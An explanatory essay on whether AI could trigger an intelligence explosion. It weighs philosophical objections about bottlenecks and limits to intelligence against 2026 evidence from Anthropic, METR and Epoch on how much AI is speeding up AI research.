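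Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start at the exponential pace set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, generation time would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generation time reached its floor, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until A approached a limit. This assumes that each generation improves A by about the same percentage. If the gains shrink instead, progress would slow sooner.

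It would be hard to tell from the early phases whether a vertical asymptote lay ahead. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

His approach also avoids part of the problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. Taking logarithms of every score can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but it cannot remove a vertical asymptote, because if A grows without limit by some date, so does log A. Other changes of scale can remove the asymptote. For example, when a machine stops making mistakes, the average time it works between them goes to infinity but its success rate only goes to 100%, and neither figure would show that the machine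 had become infinitely intelligent.

An explosion could still be fast and dangerous without a vertical asymptote. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's progress would happen every year. That is the same speed-up as in the first example of Amdahl's law.

### Bodies, cultures and slow experiments

The writer Kevin Kelly takes the point about experiments much further in The Technium's *Thinkism*, where he coins the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence is all it takes to solve problems. He accepts that people can probably build machines more intelligent than themselves, but he expects little to happen the day after. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading all the papers and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years,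 and researchers cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent would still need a particle collider. Simulations can run quickly, but someone has to check them against real processes, which still take their usual time.

Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours, orders some by courier and develops advanced nanotechnology within days. Part of this has looked less fanciful since 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins in minutes or hours, a job that could take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold replaced a great many experiments, but it was trained on about 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out by experiment over some fifty years.

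Kelly's examples mostly concern what a superintelligence could do in medicine or physics, so they bear less directly on whether one could arise. Software experiments run on computers and don't need living cells or a collider, but training runs and tests still take time, which similarly limits how quickly one generation can follow another.

The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen replied to Chalmers in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argues that intelligence depends on rich, continuous interaction with the world through senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system that improves itself by thought alone. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only as a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. Chollet similarly argues that children need a culture to develop human intelligence.

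Chalmers replies that AI can have all of these things. Designers can give a machine a body, connect it to the world or place it in a simulated one, and let it learn from human culture or alongside other machines. This answers the claim that a machine could not become intelligent, because Heylighen objects to isolated systems and Chalmers's argument does not require isolation. Language models also suggest that a system can become quite capable without a body, though they learned from what people with bodies wrote about the world.

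The reply does less to show that the process would be fast. A robot that learns to handle objects has to wait for them to fall, and a machine that learns from conversations has to wait for people to answer. Developers can run thousands of robots at once, which provides more experience per day but does not shorten a year-long experiment. If Heylighen is right that superhuman intelligence must include people, a generation could not take much less time than those people need to read the results, argue about them and decide what to do next.

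## How much room there is above human intelligence

Bottlenecks and long generations would slow an intelligence explosion, but a low limit on intelligence would end it. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is presumably finite because temperature, space and speed are. He asks why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum.

A limit can exist without being near. Nothing travels faster than light, but the fastest sprinters reach only about 12 metres a second, one 25-millionth of the speed of light. Kelly therefore needs a separate reason to think the limit of intelligence is close to the human level.

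He lists unlimited growth among the assumptions behind superhuman AI, but hardly any defender of the Singularity assumes it. Chalmers calls growth to infinity a "very strict sense" of the word and uses a more moderate one. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or another resource, and that the one behind the Singularity could too. The physicist Frank Tipler may be an exception. He argues that the universe must end in a collapse, during which intelligent machines could do an infinite amount of computing. Chalmers expects most physicists to question several steps of Tipler's argument.

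Growth towards a limit can look explosive for a long time. The standard S-shaped curve comes from the equation

dA/dt = r·A·(1 − A/K),

where A is the level of ability, r is the growth rate far below the limit, and K is the limit. While A is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. Suppose that A starts at 1 and at first doubles every year:

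| Year | No limit | Limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 512,000 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 971,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 999,000 |

After ten years, the two curves differ by about one part in a thousand. With a limit of 3 instead of a million, A would never complete a second doubling. Skeptics are right that every exponential in nature eventually bends, but we can't infer from this whether this one would bend just above the human level or far beyond it.

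### Whether minds can be ranked

Kelly also says that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because intelligence is not a single quantity. Nobody has a measure that ranks the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

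Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of this objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Combining performance across the many possible goals and environments into a single score requires weights, and no set of weights is uniquely correct. Suppose a machine is ten times as good as a person at mathematics and half as good at dealing with people. If the two skills count equally, the machine scores 5.25 and the person scores 1. If dealing with people counts for 95% of the score, the machine scores 0.975, slightly less than the person's 1.

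This is a good reason to distrust statements such as "a hundred times as intelligent as a human". Good's argument doesn't depend on them, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity and is therefore more intelligent however those activities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone will build such a machine. They expect AI systems that work differently from brains to have "strange intelligence", which is far above ours at some tasks, below ours at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make.

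But an intelligence explosion requires only machines that are better at designing AI. A permanent weakness might prevent one if it affected that work, as a weakness at choosing experiments could, but not if it affected only something like comforting a child. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give no reason to expect the weaknesses to fall within AI research. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a still greater one, and so on. It also includes one that can make a greater mind "but no more", and Kelly's denial of a single scale doesn't help us tell which of the two people might build.

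The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a machine that scored far above us on it would matter a great deal. In a debate with Chalmers, which Brockman published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), Dennett accepted that conscious AI is possible in principle. But he compared ambitious AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but would cost too much and be foolish to build. He wanted "smart tools", not artificial colleagues. Chalmers replied that companies and armies would have strong incentives to let machines act for themselves. This second disagreement is about what people will choose to build, so in Chalmers's terms it concerns defeaters.

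### Trade-offs and free lunches

Kelly argues from engineering that a device that does everything, such as a Swiss army knife, does nothing as well as a specialised tool. If so, specialised machines would beat a general one at each job. The trade-off is real when resources are fixed, but a designer with twice the resources can often improve several abilities at once. A general system can also use specialised ones, as an accountant uses a calculator.

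The "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet cited against the idea of general intelligence, looks like a mathematical proof of Kelly's point. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, the third digit is 0 half the time whatever the first two are, so every rule for guessing it is right half the time.

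Now suppose that digits tend to repeat. The strings 000 and 111 each occur 40% of the time, and the other six share the remaining 20% equally. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right about 87% of the time, while "always guess 1" is still right only half the time. The theorem covers only the average over all possible problems, and designers can build systems for the problems that actually occur.

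The theorem also implies that Einstein does no better than a mouse when their performance is averaged over all possible problems. Einstein is still far more intelligent than a mouse, so the theorem is no evidence that people are close to the maximum.

### Problems with no fast solution

Some limits come from the amount of computing a problem requires. Suppose a driver has to visit 30 towns, starting and ending in the same one, and wants to know whether any route is shorter than 2,000 kilometres. The driver can check a proposed route by adding up 30 distances. Finding a short enough route may be much harder, because there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ to choose from. A computer that tried a trillion of them a second would take about 140 billion years. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but every known method that is guaranteed to work can become impractical as the number of towns grows.

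P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can always solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Everything in P is also in NP. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which is written P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. The driver's problem is "NP-complete", which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

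McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claims that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. His formal version is very demanding. At each step, the method has to produce a program that quickly solves every problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size must keep rising from step to step.

An intelligence explosion does not need such a method, as McDermott reportedly accepted, because people cannot solve all these problems quickly either. The conjecture is also about guarantees for every case, and particular cases can be much easier. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits.

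Neural networks are an even better example. In 1988 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network of three artificial neurons can fit a set of examples perfectly. Developers can now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers because they only need settings that work well.

Skeptics still have a point about complexity. If each extra town in a route-planning problem doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more towns. On problems like that, even a superintelligence would get only slightly further than we do. If designing better AI consisted mainly of such problems, the practical limit on intelligence would be low, but the success of neural networks suggests that AI design is not mainly like this.

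### How far ahead anyone can see

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala discusses a similar argument, made by Anderson and Lawrence, that beyond some point more intelligence brings little benefit because the world is too unpredictable. For many kinds of forecast, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements.

Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the initial measurements have an error of E₀, the error after t days is

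E₀ × 2^(t/2),

and the forecast is useful until this reaches some fixed size. Measurements a thousand times better allow about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so they extend the forecast by only about twenty days. Measurements a million times better extend it by forty. The real atmosphere may be worse. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones, so that no improvement in measurement could push detailed forecasts past a few weeks.

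A superintelligence therefore probably could not predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, and wars or share prices might be just as hard to predict. But Sotala points out that a limit on prediction does not mean that people are close to reaching it, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

How much a machine could improve probably depends on the field. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers tend to perform badly. One reason is that the first group gets quick, clear feedback on a task that stays the same. A machine working as a parole officer, like a human one, would have to wait years to learn whether it had been right.

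Unpredictability matters less for design than for forecasting, because a designer can test a design and correct it. A pilot cannot predict every gust but can still land the plane by responding to each one. AI designers need to know how a change will affect the next training run, and if they are wrong, they can usually try again.

### Reasons to expect a lot of room

The physical limits on computation are far above the brain's capacity. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Estimates for the brain vary widely, but 10¹⁵ is a typical figure. Nobody could build a computer that came close to Lloyd's limit, since it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, but one that was 10²⁵ times slower would still be fifty billion times faster than the brain. Physics does rule out endless exponential growth. A machine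 that started at one kilogram and doubled its mass every year would outweigh the Earth after 83 years. Even if it spread outwards at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only as the cube of time.

Evolution gives some reason to expect that greater intelligence is possible, although spare computing capacity does not prove it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper limit so recently. McDermott, although a skeptic, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. People built civilisations within a few hundred thousand years of becoming able to, which left evolution very little time to improve the brain further.

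Evolution also worked within constraints that engineers can avoid. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult's brain has to run on about 20 watts. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about three billion cycles a second. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses ten million times as much power as a brain. These comparisons show that there is room for larger and faster machines, but they are weaker evidence that machines could think better, since processors were already far faster than neurons when AI programs could do very little.

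Games provide direct evidence of performance above the human maximum. The highest chess rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600 on computer lists. The two scales do not match exactly, but a gap of 700 points means odds of more than fifty to one. In Go, DeepMind rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero about 1,450 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol, which implies odds of about 4,000 to one. People had studied Go for thousands of years, yet Ke Jie, then the world's top player, wrote after losing to an improved AlphaGo that no human had even touched the edge of the truth of the game.

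In draughts, unlike Go, the greatest human player was close to the limit. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in over forty years, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The room above human ability therefore varies between tasks, but AI design seems more like Go, because it has far more possibilities than draughts and nobody has come close to exhausting them.

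Even if intelligence far above ours is possible, people may be unable to create it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who pointed out that nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has raised another person's from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating a superintelligence. But it may not be easier, because nobody can redesign a living brain, whereas AI developers can change a network's structure and retrain it from scratch. They have repeatedly made more capable systems this way, but skeptics dispute whether they can continue far past the human level.

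### Speed and numbers instead of better minds

Chalmers argues that even if the skeptics are right and the best possible thinking is only slightly better than ours, speed and numbers could still put a being far above us. His example is a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years. He says that if it were not as far above us as we are above a mouse, it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog.

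The example is extreme. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so the machine would have to think 158 million times as fast as the whole group. That is roughly ten times the ratio of processor speed to neuron speed. The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have finished in a second. But a much smaller speed-up would still support Chalmers's point. At a thousand times human speed, a team could do five years' thinking in less than two days.

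A million fast copies of an excellent scientist could transform the world even if none of them had a thought beyond human ability, so a low ceiling on intelligence does not show that AI would change little. This reply does not answer a skeptic who denies that there will be superintelligence, because Chalmers stipulates at the start of his argument that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. He could drop that stipulation, but then his conclusion would be about how much machines can get done, and a skeptic could accept it while still denying that each generation would have a better mind than the last.

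## Evidence from AI systems that do AI research

Developers already use AI systems to help build the next ones, which provides some evidence on questions that Good and Chalmers could only reason about. An AI system might write code people have asked for, speed up a task people have defined, carry out research people direct, or design a successor alone. Good's argument requires the last of these, but most of the evidence concerns the easier ones, and much of it comes from companies describing their own products.

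### Writing code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code and excludes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. If people wrote the 20% not credited to Claude, they would be writing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, which is odd because they now mostly direct and review Claude's work. Part of the explanation is that the 20% includes some code that Claude wrote but Anthropic's records don't credit to it, and code that other software generates automatically.

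Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives good reason to distrust such estimates. Experienced programmers in the trial believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. Those tools are long out of date, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

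Staff opinion is equally weak evidence of what AI cannot do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

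Faster coding has also made code review the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Anthropic says its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. It has added an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Speeding up a defined task

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

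This is a fair comparison between models, since they all start from the same code. The size of the speed-up is less meaningful because it depends on how inefficient that code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training, where engineers have presumably made the easy improvements already. People also chose the goal and the measure of success. As with AlphaEvolve, an automatic score showed which changes worked.

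### Research under human direction

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how people and AI divide the company's research work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes its scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and over 90% was at level 3 or above.

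"Leads" overstates the AI's role, since the person still sets the task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The company also used its own models to make the ratings. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of this method, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more demanding test, in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

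The agents designed every experiment themselves, so their work went beyond writing code. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment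 were equally common, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion about 42% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind is, and a researcher can't tell in advance which kind is coming. The test therefore shows that the models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a person's.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, so these tasks are better evidence of what people and agents can do together than of what the agents could have done alone.

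In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on one of the questions. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and the judges may have favoured their own approach. But they knew the problems well, and their verdict fits the laboratories' view that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing.

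### Designing a successor alone

Nobody has shown that an AI system can design a better successor without human help. Anthropic reports no work at level 5 in any area it measured. Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the papers they surveyed, people still audited the results and decided what to use. They warn that their survey may miss the most advanced work, because outsiders can see only what the leading laboratories publish.

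Anthropic argues that AI development could speed up greatly even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. It says that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It describes choosing directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and the rest took no time, research would go 20 times as fast.

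This could produce greater-than-human AI sooner, but it would not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because people would still choose the research directions. But the argument depends on the 5% staying at 5%. When experiments become easier to run, researchers have many more results to interpret and more options to choose between. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

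### How METR's time horizon works

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of how much work an AI system can do unaided. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI system attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. It refers to how long people take, not how long the AI system runs.

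METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through these two points has a slope, b, of about 0.585 and predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. A company that needs reliable work would care more about the 27 minutes, while one that can cheaply check the results might accept a system that often fails.

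Anthropic says that horizons have been doubling about every four months, whereas they previously doubled about every seven. It gives horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. These examples do not show acceleration on their own, since there were about 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second. METR's January 2026 table lists only an hour for Sonnet 3.7, which makes the number of doublings nearly equal in the two years.

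The latest horizons are unreliable because the tasks are too easy for the best systems. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR still considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and could say only that Mythos Preview's was at least that long. If a system solves most tasks of every length, the curve fitted to its success rate falls to 50% beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move that point by many hours. This makes it hard to tell from horizons whether progress sped up during 2026, when AI was doing more of the research.

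### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests. It combines many benchmarks into one score by a method that psychologists developed for examinations. The method estimates an ability C for each AI system, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

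fits the results as well as possible. A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare two systems that never took the same test, provided that enough other systems link the tests together.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023. The best score reached 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra, it rose by about 16 points a year.

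The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the acceleration. The index began rising faster in 2024, when Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code. Over the next two years, AI took over most of the coding and a growing share of the research, but the best public score kept rising at about the same rate. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and judged that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat.

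AI could have contributed to research even if the index rose at a steady rate. Suppose AI doubles a laboratory's research effort in a year, but each point on the index becomes twice as hard to gain. The index still rises by 15 points a year, when without AI it would have slowed to 7.5. Automation may also have sped up research only slightly. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast.

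A steady rise on this index can also correspond to exponential growth on another measure. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score rose about 24 points while METR's time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is almost six doublings, or about four points per doubling. If that relation continues, a gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles about every three months. Naam is right that the public index shows no explosion, but it does show rapid growth that could continue without one.

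### METR's study of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

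The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones (*Epoch AI*, online reference page). By this measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

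Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would presumably make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with other companies misleading.

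Part of the conflict with the public index comes from unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. But a constant delay before release would shift the public curve later without flattening it. So if Anthropic's acceleration is real and its competitors have kept up, the public index should steepen as these or similar models come out. If only Anthropic has sped up, part of its acceleration may have come from catching up with the leader.

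METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, progress is now twice as fast as before and would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI makes it about two-thirds faster.

In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, but they could still be consistent with METR's own estimate. If staff work took up 44% of the time needed to improve a model and nothing else sped up, doing that work 12 times as fast would make the whole process about two-thirds faster.

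The study has serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by arguing that details of what is driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other doubts that METR raised. The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period.

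METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, but it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the study appeared, and investors may like a company whose product speeds up its own research. But a high estimate was not clearly in Anthropic's interest, because it brought the company closer to a limit it had set for itself.

### The twofold threshold

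Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more compute or other inputs.

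Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration, but its early November filing for the share sale said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic already has. The study's estimate of 1.9 is inconclusive because its range, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2. METR's baseline also may not be the fastest sustained rate, which the policy requires.

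METR also examined the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This is a good reason not to treat a company's own finding of slow progress as decisive, even when the company has reported many of its other results carefully.

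### What people expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected AI to become good at coding first and then gradually take over research, which looks right so far. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit that expectation.

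Researchers at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress, so the difference does not show which group is right. The 25 participants also do not represent the field. The team invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found similar disagreement about how likely a dramatic acceleration is.

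METR found a larger speed-up than some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. Others expect much faster progress. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

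The skeptics' predictions have also partly held up. Anthropic's code reviewers have become the kind of bottleneck that Chollet expected, and much of the evidence fits the growing friction that *Lossy self-improvement* predicted. But both predictions are compatible with research going two or ten times as fast, because neither includes an estimate of how severe the bottlenecks or friction will be.

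### One speed-up or a series of them

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. A single doubling of the pace cannot answer that. The table shows three ways in which events could continue after a year at twice the old pace:

| What happens next | Pace in year 1 | Pace in year 2 | Pace in year 3 | Total, in years of progress at the old pace |
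|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed-up fades | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| It stays the same | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| It doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

If ideas get harder to find faster than AI can compensate, the first row is the most likely. The second would follow if AI took over a fixed share of the work and no more. An intelligence explosion requires something like the third. METR's data covers roughly the first year, when all three rows are the same.

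Recent estimates do not establish that the acceleration is compounding, although the figures rise. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later at about 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times, but its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, and its margin of error includes all three figures. To detect compounding, researchers would need to measure the pace in several successive periods with the same method and find differences larger than the errors.

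The evidence counts against the view that AI cannot contribute to AI research without a theory of intelligence. It also fits poorly with the claim that AI has already set off an explosion, since people still direct the work and the public index is not rising much faster than before. Whether the present speed-up will fade or compound depends on bottlenecks that outsiders cannot examine. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.
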